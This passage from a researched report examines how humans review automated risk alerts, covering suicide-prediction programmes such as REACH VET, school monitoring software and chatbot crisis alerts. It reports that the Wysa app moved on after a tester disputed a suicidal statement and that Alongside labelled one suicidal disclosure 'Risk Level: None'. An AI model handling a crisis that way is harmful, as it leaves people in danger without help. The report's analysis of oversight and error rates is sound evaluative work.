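A similar shift could easily happen with risk alerts. A health service might answer criticism of a PPV below 5% by saying that a clinician reviews every alert, without knowing how many true alerts the clinician dismisses. If a clinician dismisses an alert and the patient then dies, the investigation will find that the clinician made that decision.

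Green wants to keep human judgement. Under his proposal, a public agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

The Allegheny findings are the most direct counterexample to Green's first claim, and he acknowledges them as an exception. Other researchers accept much of the criticism but reject the conclusion that review generally fails. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that success depends on the system's design, reviewers' abilities and motives, and the conditions in which they work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as one layer of protection that can't address every risk, and calls for ways to evaluate how well it works.

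Much of the disagreement arises because people use "review" to mean different tasks. Green's strongest evidence concerns judges and experimental subjects who second-guess a prediction, which clinicians also do poorly. The hotline staff did better when they had facts the model lacked. Green is right that having a reviewer doesn't prove a system is safe, and his demand for evidence is reasonable for hospitals too, whatever the law requires. But the evidence doesn't justify giving up on reviewers who can examine the patient or speak to the person.

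### Review when time is short

People often object that review wastes time in an emergency, when a patient with sepsis may need antibiotics within hours. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what staff would do immediately without a review.

Let B and H again be the good done by acting on a true alert and the harm done by acting on a false one, and let D be the part of B that is lost if review delays the action. In the worked example, there are 19.9 false alerts for each true one. A reviewer who dismisses 90% of them prevents 17.9 needless actions for each true alert. But a fifth of the people with true alerts then get no help, and the other four fifths get it later. Ignoring the cost of staff time, reviewing first is better than acting on every alert when

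17.9 × H > 0.2 × B + 0.8 × D

- For forced admission, where B was twice H, reviewing first is always better, however long it takes. Even then, a PPV of 29% falls short of the 33% needed to justify admission.
- For a phone call, where B was 50 times H, reviewing first is better only if the delay costs less than about a fifth of the benefit.
- If B is more than about 90 times H, staff should act on every alert at once, because even an instant review would do more harm by dismissing true alerts than it prevented.

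Sending a nurse to check a patient on the ward probably belongs in the last group. It takes a few minutes, rarely harms anyone, and is the best available review because the nurse gains information the software doesn't have. She can retake the patient's vital signs and call a doctor while someone else reads the record. Treatments with real risks can wait for her findings, unless the patient is plainly in danger.

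The same reasoning applies to suicide risk. Nock and colleagues studied emergency patients, 12.9% of whom attempted suicide within a month. The researchers judged that cheap measures, such as a safety plan or follow-up contact, would be worth their cost even for patients with the lowest predicted risk. Staff could offer these measures to everyone without waiting for a score or a reviewer, and save careful assessment for decisions about hospital admission or intensive support.

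Time pressure also weakens review. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which it increased people's reliance on software, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that reviewers who must check every decision start rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. If reviewers have 30 seconds for an alert that needs 15 minutes, the service can hire more reviewers, raise the alert threshold, or limit the response to something safe enough to offer without review.

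## Suicide-risk alerts in health services

Suicide prevention programmes usually have days or weeks to respond to an alert, so a clinician who knows the patient has time to review the record and decide what to do. The best-studied example is REACH VET, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) launched nationally in 2017.

### How REACH VET works

Once a month, software scores everyone who has used VA health care in the past two years, about 6.3 million people, for suicide risk. The original model had 61 inputs, including recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, certain medicines, and diagnoses such as depression, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). The 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each facility go on a list, which adds up to roughly 6,300 people a month nationwide, or about 45 per facility.

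A coordinator at the facility opens the list on a dashboard, works out which clinician knows each patient best, and notifies that clinician. The clinician re-evaluates the patient's care and has two weeks to contact the patient for an unscripted conversation. Matthew Miller, who directs suicide prevention at the VA, told Government Executive that staff tell veterans they have been identified as at elevated risk, offer help and ask what they think of it. The help may be a safety plan (a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to call), closer monitoring or a change of treatment.

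The cut-off is a quota for each facility rather than a fixed risk score, so a patient on one facility's list can have a lower score than a patient left off another's. Some coordinators told Government Executive that, even with the quota, large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep trying to reach veterans who did not respond.

Staff took several years to carry out the procedure consistently, according to figures from McCarthy. The last row is the share of all listed patients whom staff reached.

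| | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clinician acknowledged the alert | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician re-evaluated care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Staff attempted outreach | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Staff reached the patient | 32% | 61% | 88% |

### Fewer recorded attempts

Patients often enter the top 0.1% after a crisis, such as a suicide attempt or a hospital admission. Most crises pass, so these patients tend to do better in the following months whether or not anyone calls them. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that recovery would look like an effect of REACH VET.

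McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, tried to remove it with a "triple-difference" design covering 173,313 people:

1. They measured how much each outcome changed between the six months before a patient entered the top 0.1% and the six months after.
2. They subtracted the change among patients just below the cut-off, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%, whom the programme did not contact.
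3. They made the same calculation for patients from 2014 and 2015, whom the model would have listed if it had existed, and subtracted that result too.

The table applies these steps to the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt.

| Change after entering the group | Programme running, 2017–2018 | Before the programme, 2014–2015 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top 0.1% | −10 points | −7 points |
| Just below the cut-off | −4 points | −3 points |
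| Difference | −6 points | −4 points |

Recorded attempts fell by 10 percentage points among listed patients, but they had fallen by 7 points among similar patients when there was no programme. After all three subtractions, the programme's estimated effect is a 2-point reduction.

The published reduction in the probability of a recorded attempt is larger, at 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6) after adjustment for age and sex. The adjustment more than doubles the effect, which is odd because the listed patients in the two periods had almost the same average age (49.8 and 49.4) and were nearly all men (93% and 94%). The estimate for new safety plans also doubled, from 3.6 to 7.7 points. The cause may be the statistical model behind the adjusted figures rather than age or sex. Among the 40,816 listed patients, an effect of 2 points would mean about 800 fewer people with a recorded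 attempt, and 5 points about 2,000.

Other outcomes improved modestly. For every 100 listed patients, the programme accounted for about 31 more completed appointments over six months, eight fewer mental health admissions and three fewer days with an emergency visit. The number of outpatient mental health visits did not change detectably.

The design depends on the groups having similar trends in the absence of the programme, but for most outcomes other than appointments, McCarthy and colleagues found small differences in trend before patients entered the list. However, closer attention probably leads staff to record more attempts, which would hide part of any real benefit. The evidence that the programme reduces attempts is encouraging, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

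### No detected fall in deaths

Of 30,288 listed patients with cause-of-death data, 84 (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) comparable patients from before the programme. The difference was well within the range expected by chance. The researchers had about 150,000 observations and calculated that they would have needed about 430,000 to detect a 10% fall in suicides.

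A longer follow-up, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025), also found no benefit. It used 266,246 observations and death certificates through 2021. The hazard ratio for suicide was 1.18 at six months (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.69), 1.25 at 12 months (0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 at 24 months (0.68 to 1.24). Deaths from all causes did not change either.

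These intervals are wide but informative. At 12 months, the data fit poorly with a fall in suicides of more than 6%, while at 24 months they are compatible with a fall of up to 32%. Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients. REACH VET adds a few thousand new patients a month, so it would need decades to enrol that many.

Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may help people who would survive an attempt more than it helps those who would die. People who die by suicide are more often male, older and physically ill than those who survive an attempt, and they tend to use more lethal methods. Alternatively, the fall in attempts may be smaller than the published figure, which would make a visible effect on deaths unlikely.

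### What a clinician can infer from the list

An early VA study found that patients in the top 0.1% of predicted risk died by suicide at 30 times the average rate. The average rate is so low that this finding is consistent with 0.28% of listed patients dying within six months.

About 36 in 100,000 VA patients die by suicide in a year, or roughly 1 in 5,600 in six months. Among listed patients in the evaluation, 1 in 360 died by suicide in six months. That is about 15 times the average, or half the multiple in the early study. Outreach cannot explain the difference between the two studies, because the rate was just as low among similar patients before the programme began. The multiple may be lower because the evaluation began following patients when they newly entered the top tier.

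Whichever multiple is right, the clinician can infer that the patient belongs to a group with a much higher suicide rate than most of her patients, and that the patient's treatment is worth checking. She cannot infer that this patient is suicidal now or will probably die by suicide. In the next six months, 359 of every 360 people on the list did not die by suicide.

Under the action threshold given earlier, p* = H ÷ (H + B), an action aimed only at preventing suicide is justified at a risk of 0.28% if it does at least 356 times as much good for someone who would otherwise die as harm to someone who would not. A friendly call from a familiar clinician could plausibly meet that standard, but forced admission almost certainly could not.

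Of the same 30,288 patients, 675 died, 158 of them from external causes other than suicide, such as accidents and overdoses. A clinician who reviews a listed patient's care only for signs of suicidal thinking would overlook the causes of most of these deaths.

A patient's absence from the list is very weak evidence that they are safe. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, recalculated the scores of all VA patients for five months of 2018 and checked their outcomes over the next 30 days.

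| Monthly average | Suicide | Suicide or recorded attempt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Events among all patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Events among the top 0.1% | 3.4 | 325 |
| PPV | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Share of events outside the top 0.1% | 98.1% | 85.5% |

Even a perfect model would have a positive predictive value of only 2.8% for suicide here, because the list had about 6,300 places and there were only 179 suicides. The result for attempts was much better, perhaps partly because Harris and colleagues counted some attempts from diagnosis codes, which may have been repeated for old attempts.

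The list's size also limits what the programme can achieve. If outreach had prevented every suicide among listed patients in the following 30 days, it would have saved about 41 lives a year, out of some 2,150 suicides among VA patients. Veteran suicides fell from 6,662 in 2023 to 6,488 in 2024, according to Army Times' *Veteran suicides declined in 2024 for second straight year* (2026), but that drop of 174 is well above 41 and has too many other possible causes to be evidence about REACH VET. The model also covers only VA patients, who accounted for just 38% of veteran suicides in 2021.

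A longer list would find more of the patients who die by suicide, but it would require contacting disproportionately more people. In the early VA study, the top 5% of patients accounted for 24% of suicides. Covering them would mean contacting about 314,000 people, 50 times as many as now, to reach roughly ten times as many of those who die by suicide.

### Women and version 2.0

In 2024 The Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the model's list of variables. The model raised the scores of veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but had no variable that did the same for any group of women, according to The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024). It also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both of which raise suicide risk among women veterans. About one in three women tell their VA clinician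 that they experienced military sexual trauma, compared with one in 50 men.

Miller replied that the VA had considered sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, and that it was not among the strongest predictors. He said that divorce and widowhood predicted suicide in men but not in women.

Even if that account of the statistics is accurate, the model may still work poorly for women. More than nine in ten of the patients in the evaluations were men, and a model fitted to mostly male deaths will give more weight to whatever predicts those. But nobody can tell from a list of variables how well the model works for women. The VA would have to publish the share of suicides and attempts that the model catches among women and among men. It declined to give The Fuller Project data on the veterans it had flagged unless the newsroom filed a freedom of information request.

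The VA began using version 2.0 in June 2025. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), this version added military sexual trauma and partner violence as predictors and dropped race and ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the developers used 650 predictors and the 2016 to 2019 records of more than 7 million veterans. It also reports that the new version identifies cases better and performs equitably across demographic groups.

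Adding variables that matter to a group does not always improve predictions for it. Veterans who have recently been in prison, jail or court have one of the highest suicide rates of any VA patients, but the original REACH VET model had no input for this. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports that refitting the model to these veterans alone raised the positive predictive value for suicide attempts and deaths only from 11.7% to 12.4%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Adding four predictors, including family discord and severe pain, made it slightly worse. Removing race from the model does not guarantee equal accuracy either, because the death records used to build it miss more suicides in some groups than in others.

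The evaluations by McCarthy and Dent covered the original model. Version 2.0 puts different people on the list, so its effect on suicide attempts and deaths needs to be measured again.

### Alerts during a visit

Kaiser Permanente Northern California uses a suicide-risk model with patients who are already seeking help, whereas REACH VET has to find people and persuade them to talk. Kaiser uses the model at intake visits for a virtual mental health programme, which handles more than 5,000 of these visits a month. *Predicting and Preventing Suicide at Entry to Mental Health Care* describes how the organisation designed the procedure with patients and clinicians. The aim is to help clinicians notice "silent sufferers" while keeping the extra work manageable.

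Suicide risk is hard for a model to predict at intake because new patients often have little mental health history on record. *Validation of a Multivariable Model to Predict Suicide Attempt* therefore tested an existing model on intake appointments from 2012 to 2022. The model remained accurate among nearly a million patients, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Medical records, AI offer clues for spotting suicide risk*. Accuracy on past records cannot show that flagging patients at intake prevents suicide attempts. That would require a comparison with clinics that don't use flags.

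Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health in Michigan and HealthPartners in Minnesota set up such a comparison. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan covering more than 50 mental health clinics and about 395,000 patients. In a stepped-wedge design, also used in the SCREEN sepsis trial, the clinics switch from usual care to the new procedure at randomly chosen times.

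Under usual care, patients fill in a questionnaire that asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. If a patient skips the question or answers no, the process may stop there. This is a serious gap, because McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides in VA data occurred among patients who had screened negative on the same question. In the trial, clinicians are instructed to go on to a fuller assessment when the model flags a patient, even if the patient answered no. The model is not used to decide what treatment follows.

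The main outcome is suicide attempts, fatal or not, within 90 and 180 days of a visit. Enrolment was due to end in July 2025, and no results appear to have come out yet. The results will matter because Vanderbilt's trial of pop-ups was far too small to measure attempts.

The trial may not give a clear answer. Stumbo and colleagues expect attempts after about 0.6% of visits, but say the trial can detect an absolute difference of 1.5%. A rate of 0.6% cannot fall by 1.5 percentage points. The 1.5% figure makes sense only for flagged patients, whose rate is much higher, and even among them it would be a large effect. All three systems also have long experience of suicide prevention, so a model might add less in their clinics than elsewhere.

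### Risk categories or an assessment for everyone

In England, by contrast, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service, advises against using prediction models to judge whether someone who has self-harmed will do so again. NHS England repeated the advice in its 2025 guidance on suicide prevention. Spittal and colleagues agree, and would replace risk categories with a needs assessment and aftercare for everyone treated for self-harm.

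The case for assessing patients' needs instead of labelling their risk rests on three premises. First, models miss so many people that a "low risk" label is falsely reassuring and can become a reason to refuse help. Second, a "high risk" label may prompt defensive or coercive care. Third, people benefit from having their needs assessed whatever their risk, including needs for help with housing, pain, drinking or an untreated illness.

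Seyedsalehi and colleagues defend the use of models because services with limited staff have to decide which patients get more care, and currently rely on clinicians' subjective judgement to do so. They argue that a model should therefore be compared with that judgement rather than with perfect prediction. They also object that the evidence review behind NICE's advice included only two studies of such models, and that several models have since predicted well in new patients.

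An invented example shows where the two sides disagree. A service treats 1,000 people for self-harm, of whom 160 will self-harm again within a year. It has enough staff either to give 200 people intensive follow-up, which prevents a quarter of repeat episodes, or to spread the same hours over all 1,000.

| Use of the same staff hours | People reached who would self-harm again | Episodes prevented |
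|---|---:|---:|
| Intensive follow-up for 200 people chosen at random | 32 | 8 |
| Intensive follow-up for the model's top 200 | 64 | 16 |
| Brief follow-up for all 1,000, if it prevents 5% | 160 | 8 |
| Brief follow-up for all 1,000, if it prevents 15% | 160 | 24 |

In this example, the model finds 40% of the people who will self-harm again. Brief follow-up for everyone does better if its effect is more than 40% of the effect of intensive follow-up, which means preventing more than 10% of episodes. A more accurate model raises this threshold. The choice between brief follow-up for everyone and intensive follow-up for those the model flags therefore depends at least as much on how the benefit of care changes with its intensity as on the model's accuracy, but the published debate is mostly about accuracy.

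Whether a ranked list is useful also depends on the size of the population. NICE's advice concerns people who have already harmed themselves and are being seen by a clinician. The VA is choosing among 6.3 million patients, and assessing each of them for 15 minutes would take about 1.6 million staff hours every month. A health system can reasonably offer every self-harm patient a full assessment and also use a ranked list to decide whom to phone among millions of others.

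Even when ranking patients by risk makes sense, the VA's list may not be the best one. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped refine the original model, told Government Executive that applying a different model to recently hospitalised veterans would find three times as many of those who die by suicide for the same money and effort. That estimate comes from his own continuing research, but it is a fair challenge to the claim that REACH VET uses scarce staff efficiently.

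No existing study settles the dispute. The evaluation of REACH VET compared outreach with no outreach, so it cannot show whether patients chosen by their own clinicians would have benefited as much. The stepped-wedge trial will test whether a model adds anything to questionnaires, but both groups of clinics still use risk categories. A decisive trial would randomly assign services either to assess everyone's needs or to direct extra care by risk score, give both groups the same staff hours, and count repeat self-harm, deaths and involuntary admissions. If using scores led to fewer deaths and attempts without more detention, the case for abandoning them would be weak. If the results were equal, assessing everyone's needs would be preferable because it requires no model and does not label patients by risk.

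### When an alert leads to forced admission

Stumbo and colleagues report that patients and clinicians worry that risk models could lead to coercive or inappropriate treatment. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Mental health admissions fell among patients listed by REACH VET, which is somewhat reassuring. But the published figure does not separate voluntary from involuntary admissions, and it comes from a programme where the standard response is to offer help.

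Harm from involuntary admission is difficult to measure. The suicide rate is high in the weeks after people leave a psychiatric hospital, but hospitals admit people who were already at risk of suicide, so this does not show that admission caused the deaths.

In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) estimated the effects of involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Whichever doctor is available decides whether to detain someone, and some doctors detain people much more often than others. For people on whom doctors would disagree, the decision therefore depends largely on which doctor they happen to see. In that group, involuntary hospitalisation roughly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. It also nearly doubled the chance of being charged with a violent crime. Loss of housing and earnings may be part of the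 reason.

The result comes from one county, covers people detained as a danger to others as well as to themselves, and does not apply to patients whom almost any doctor would admit. It is still the most relevant evidence for risk alerts, because a score is most likely to change the decision when the doctor is undecided. If detention makes death more likely for patients in these undecided cases, even a very high predicted risk does not justify detaining them.

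## Self-harm alerts in schools and chatbots

Schools and chatbot companies look for suicide risk in what people write, usually without knowing their medical history. A principal or company employee with no clinical training may review the alerts. Schools and companies seldom learn whether the people they flagged, or failed to flag, later came to harm, so they can rarely calculate the PPV or sensitivity of their alerts.

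### Jokes, homework and hints

Software that checks words without their context will flag the same sentence whether it is a cry for help, a joke, a song lyric or a line in a school essay. School systems have flagged web pages containing the Book of Genesis, *Romeo and Juliet* and writing about Martin Luther King Jr., according to the Knight Institute. *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press (AP) article by Lurye (2025), describes a student in Lawrence, Kansas, who said she set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

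Some students write false statements on purpose. Brittani Phillips, a middle school counsellor in Putnam County, Florida, told EdSurge that boys occasionally type that a relative has abused them to see whether she will follow up. No one can tell from the text alone that a statement is a test, so Phillips has to talk to the boy even if she suspects a joke.

The opposite error happens when someone hints at danger over many messages without stating it. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), an assessment done with psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, calls these hints "breadcrumbs". The researchers posed as young people in more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps. Wysa, a consumer app with over 6 million users, treated several signs of bulimia as ordinary worries and began its crisis procedure only when the tester named a laxative. After making a suicidal statement,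 a tester could choose the reply "You misunderstood", and the app would move on without further questions.

Wysa's chief executive objected that the researchers had tested a free self-help tool for adults, not a crisis service, and had left out the company's separate product for schools (Prothero, 2026, *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing*). But the consumer app accepts users from age 13 and doesn't check their age.

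### From a student's message to the school office

Thousands of US school districts use monitoring software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle monitors whatever students type on a school device, at school or at home, a reporter told KNKX (2025). Gaggle says that when its software finds signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, "trained safety professionals" check for false positives before the company contacts the school. A lawsuit by students in Lawrence alleges that outside contractors do this work, according to the AI Incident Database. Once Gaggle contacts the school, staff decide whether to speak to the student, phone the parents or call the police.

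Companies don't disclose their false alert rates, so outsiders depend on records kept by school districts. Lurye reports that Gaggle sent one such district, Lawrence, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds to be nothing of concern, including more than 200 from homework. They later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

Officials therefore took over a third of the alerts seriously. This share isn't comparable with the far lower PPVs of suicide models in health services, because Lawrence counted any alert that staff thought deserved attention, whether or not harm followed and whether it concerned suicide, violence or something else. If Gaggle's reviewers had already screened these alerts, as the company describes, most of the alerts they passed on were still of no concern.

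Alerts can involve a large share of students. An investigation by The Seattle Times and the AP, republished in Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, found that nearly 2,200 students in the Vancouver district, about 10% of its enrolment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year. At the district's arts school, about one in four students were. One student there had to go to the principal's office because of a short story with a mildly violent scene.

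A counsellor at another Vancouver school said that even a false alarm gives her a chance to meet a student she doesn't know. A needless conversation does little harm, so the action threshold can be low and a low PPV may be acceptable. This argument holds only if the alert leads to nothing more than a conversation and the student doesn't mind what the counsellor has read. Fortune (2025) reported that one alert in Vancouver concerned a gay teenager's online diary entry about homophobic parents. If a school passed such an entry on to the parents, it could put the student in more danger.

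### A chatbot that calls the counsellor

Phillips's school uses Alongside, a chatbot for students in grades 4 to 12. It teaches them to cope with everyday problems and alerts school staff when a student seems at risk of harm.

At about 7 p.m. one spring evening, Phillips received a "severe" alert about an eighth grader. She spent the evening on the phone with his mother, trying to work out how much danger he was in, and also called the police. The mother could describe how her son was behaving, which neither the software nor the counsellor could see. He is now in ninth grade, and Phillips believes the episode built trust with the family. Nobody can tell from one case whether he would have come to harm without the alert.

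By February of the following school year, Phillips had received 19 severe alerts from 393 active users. Some students had triggered several, so fewer than 5% of users had triggered any. That is manageable for a counsellor responsible for about 360 middle schoolers, though it means she is on call in the evenings.

Common Sense Media tested what happens after an alert by simulating crises on Alongside and on Sonar, a service in which students text with human coaches. On both, a person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Common Sense Media rated Sonar's overall risk as minimal and Alongside's as low. It attributed the lower risk compared with consumer apps to the people involved, because the underlying technology was no better.

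The tests also showed that Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a counsellor looking through the dashboard might have overlooked a student in crisis. In the handover that Common Sense Media documents, the counsellor receives the student's answers to structured questions but not the earlier chat. This protects the student's privacy but prevents the counsellor from checking the label against the conversation. Alongside says that clinicians review flagged chats, and it told Prothero that it had since carried out the assessment's recommendations.

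Sonar has a human coach in every conversation, while AI suggests replies and flags concerns. The coaches have a relevant degree and 40 to 60 hours of training but are not licensed clinicians. Licensed staff watch the conversations in real time. A coach handles an average of about 15 active conversations an hour. At busy times this rises to 30 or more, which leaves an average of two minutes or less for each, although only some need attention at any moment. Common Sense Media warns that coaches under these conditions may approve the suggested replies without much thought, a form of automation bias.

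The assessment shows that both services can respond quickly, but not how often they do. The researchers used three test accounts on Alongside and one on Sonar, and did not measure how many harmless conversations would lead to a call home. Common Sense Media takes funding from industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, although it says funders have no influence over the results.

### When the police respond

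A false alert does considerably more harm when the police are called. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee wrote in a school chat that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's" after her friends had been teasing her by calling her Mexican. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

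Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had misused the system, and that it should be used to find early warning signs before a problem reaches the police. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Such a law leaves reviewers little discretion to dismiss a message they think is a tasteless joke.

Alerts about self-harm can also end in detention. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. They led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, about one for every seven alerts. The total probably excludes many alerts that school staff handled themselves, since Vancouver, a much smaller district, had more than four times that number of flagged students in a single year. The district's figures don't show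 how many of the 72 children were in danger.

Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and unhelpful to their mental health. His account does not measure that harm. The finding from Allegheny County that involuntary admission raised the risk of death in borderline cases also suggests harm, but it concerns people whom a doctor had examined, not students whom police visited because of a message.

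Lawrence officials say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If even a few of those students would otherwise have died, the benefit is very large. But the number of threats detected can't show how many deaths Gaggle prevented, because friends, parents or teachers might have noticed some of the threats anyway.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A human reviewer can also make the right decision and fail to stop the response. This happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. The alert came from Omnilert, software that searches images from school cameras for guns, and it concerned a student holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

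- At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert sent the alert.
- By 7:06, two school safety managers and a police department official had reviewed and cancelled it.
- At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- At 7:23, the first officers arrived, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police drew their guns on the 16-year-old student. Maryland's education inspector general later found that 15 people had received the alert, including ten in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal had opened it from a text message and enlarged the image, which can hide the cancellation notice. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

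The school system says it sends alerts to principals only to keep them informed, but anyone who received the alert could start a police response, and the reviewers' cancellation was just another text message. A review can protect people only if its outcome can stop the response. This is especially important because fewer than 1% of the system's thousands of alerts had required the police. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, having everyone view them in the same app, and training staff and police twice a year.

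### How ChatGPT notifies a trusted contact

Chatbot companies face the same problem with far more people, whom they have never met. OpenAI's optional notification feature gives the user more say than school monitoring does. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. An adult user names one other adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. Either of them can end the arrangement later.
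2. Automated monitoring looks for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern.
3. If it finds one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person.
4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers see a possible serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It contains no transcript or details of the chat.

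When users consent in advance, a false alert does less harm because it goes to someone they chose, who already knows why it might come. A worried friend is also much less frightening than a police officer. But some of the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

Reviewers check every message to a contact, but they do not check the warning that the user sees in step 3. A novelist writing about a suicidal character could therefore be warned that ChatGPT may contact her sister, even though no person has read the conversation yet. But the warning may also be the most useful step for someone in real danger, because it encourages them to reach out at once.

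Because the notification leaves out the transcript, the contact doesn't know whether the user mentioned a passing thought or a detailed plan, and has to ask. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not reflect exactly what the user is going through.

Alerts for parents of teenagers work similarly. Trained reviewers check for signs of acute distress, and parents may receive a notification but cannot read the conversations, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) adds that the company may also give emergency responders the information they need to protect the teenager. By July 2026, OpenAI had extended the alerts to violations of its rules on violence, according to DonanımHaber's *OpenAI, ChatGPT ebeveyn bildirimlerini şiddet ihlalleri için genişletiyor*. The alert goes to the parent even if the teenager would have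 chosen someone else, which is a problem if the parent is causing the distress. In such a case, Sonar's coaches can decide against calling home.

### Which error rates are public

OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact doesn't report how many notifications the company expects to send, what share of automated alerts the reviewers dismiss, how many notifications concern people who were not in danger, or how many people in danger the system misses. Its only performance figure is the one-hour target, and it doesn't report how often reviewers meet it.

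OpenAI publishes other counts, but none of them measures how often a self-harm alert is right. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments and 126,597 reports about child exploitation in the first half of 2026. The company also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

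OpenAI has promised a report in early 2027 on how well its safeguards worked in the second half of 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026). A count of notifications would be of limited use without data on the outcomes. OpenAI could estimate a PPV by asking contacts what they found when they checked in. It would be much harder to count the people the system missed, because the company doesn't normally learn of a user's death.

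Promising that people will review every notification limits how many OpenAI can send, which makes misses likely. If the company employed 100 reviewers who each worked 40 hours a week and spent ten minutes on a case, they could review 24,000 cases a week. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT. If all of them had named a contact, the reviewers could look at about one in 40.

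### A reviewed account and no call to the police

In one case, OpenAI staff reviewed an account, decided against a referral, and later learned that the account's owner had killed people. The case concerns violence against others, but reviewers of self-harm alerts make the same kind of decision.

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection systems flagged the account of an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026). They decided not to, and the company banned the account. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people, including five children at a local school, and then herself.

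OpenAI confirmed the review. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company said the account did not meet its standard for a referral, which required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It said it tries not to refer too many people because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

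The employees seem to have followed the rule they had. The rule was partly at fault, because a person can plan violence without telling a chatbot the target, method or date. OpenAI has since changed its criteria to allow for this and brought in mental health and behavioural professionals to help with difficult cases. The company said it would refer the same account today, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to the town in April. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in September for failing to warn the police.

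Police already knew the attacker from earlier contacts about her mental health, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*, so a referral might not have prevented the attack. The case also doesn't show where to set the threshold for referrals, because people with similar accounts who never hurt anyone don't appear in the news. A lower threshold would send police to more of these people.

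The attacker responded to the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting. Closing an account removes conversations that might have shown the danger growing, while the person remains at risk.

### Whether people stop confiding

Monitoring works only if people keep writing about their problems where the software can read them. According to TechYes' *Schools are using AI to monitor students on provided laptops*, a Vancouver counsellor told the AP that Gaggle is good at detecting suicide and self-harm risk, but that students look for workarounds once it has caught them. One counsellor's observation doesn't show how many students stop writing or whether they turn to somebody else.

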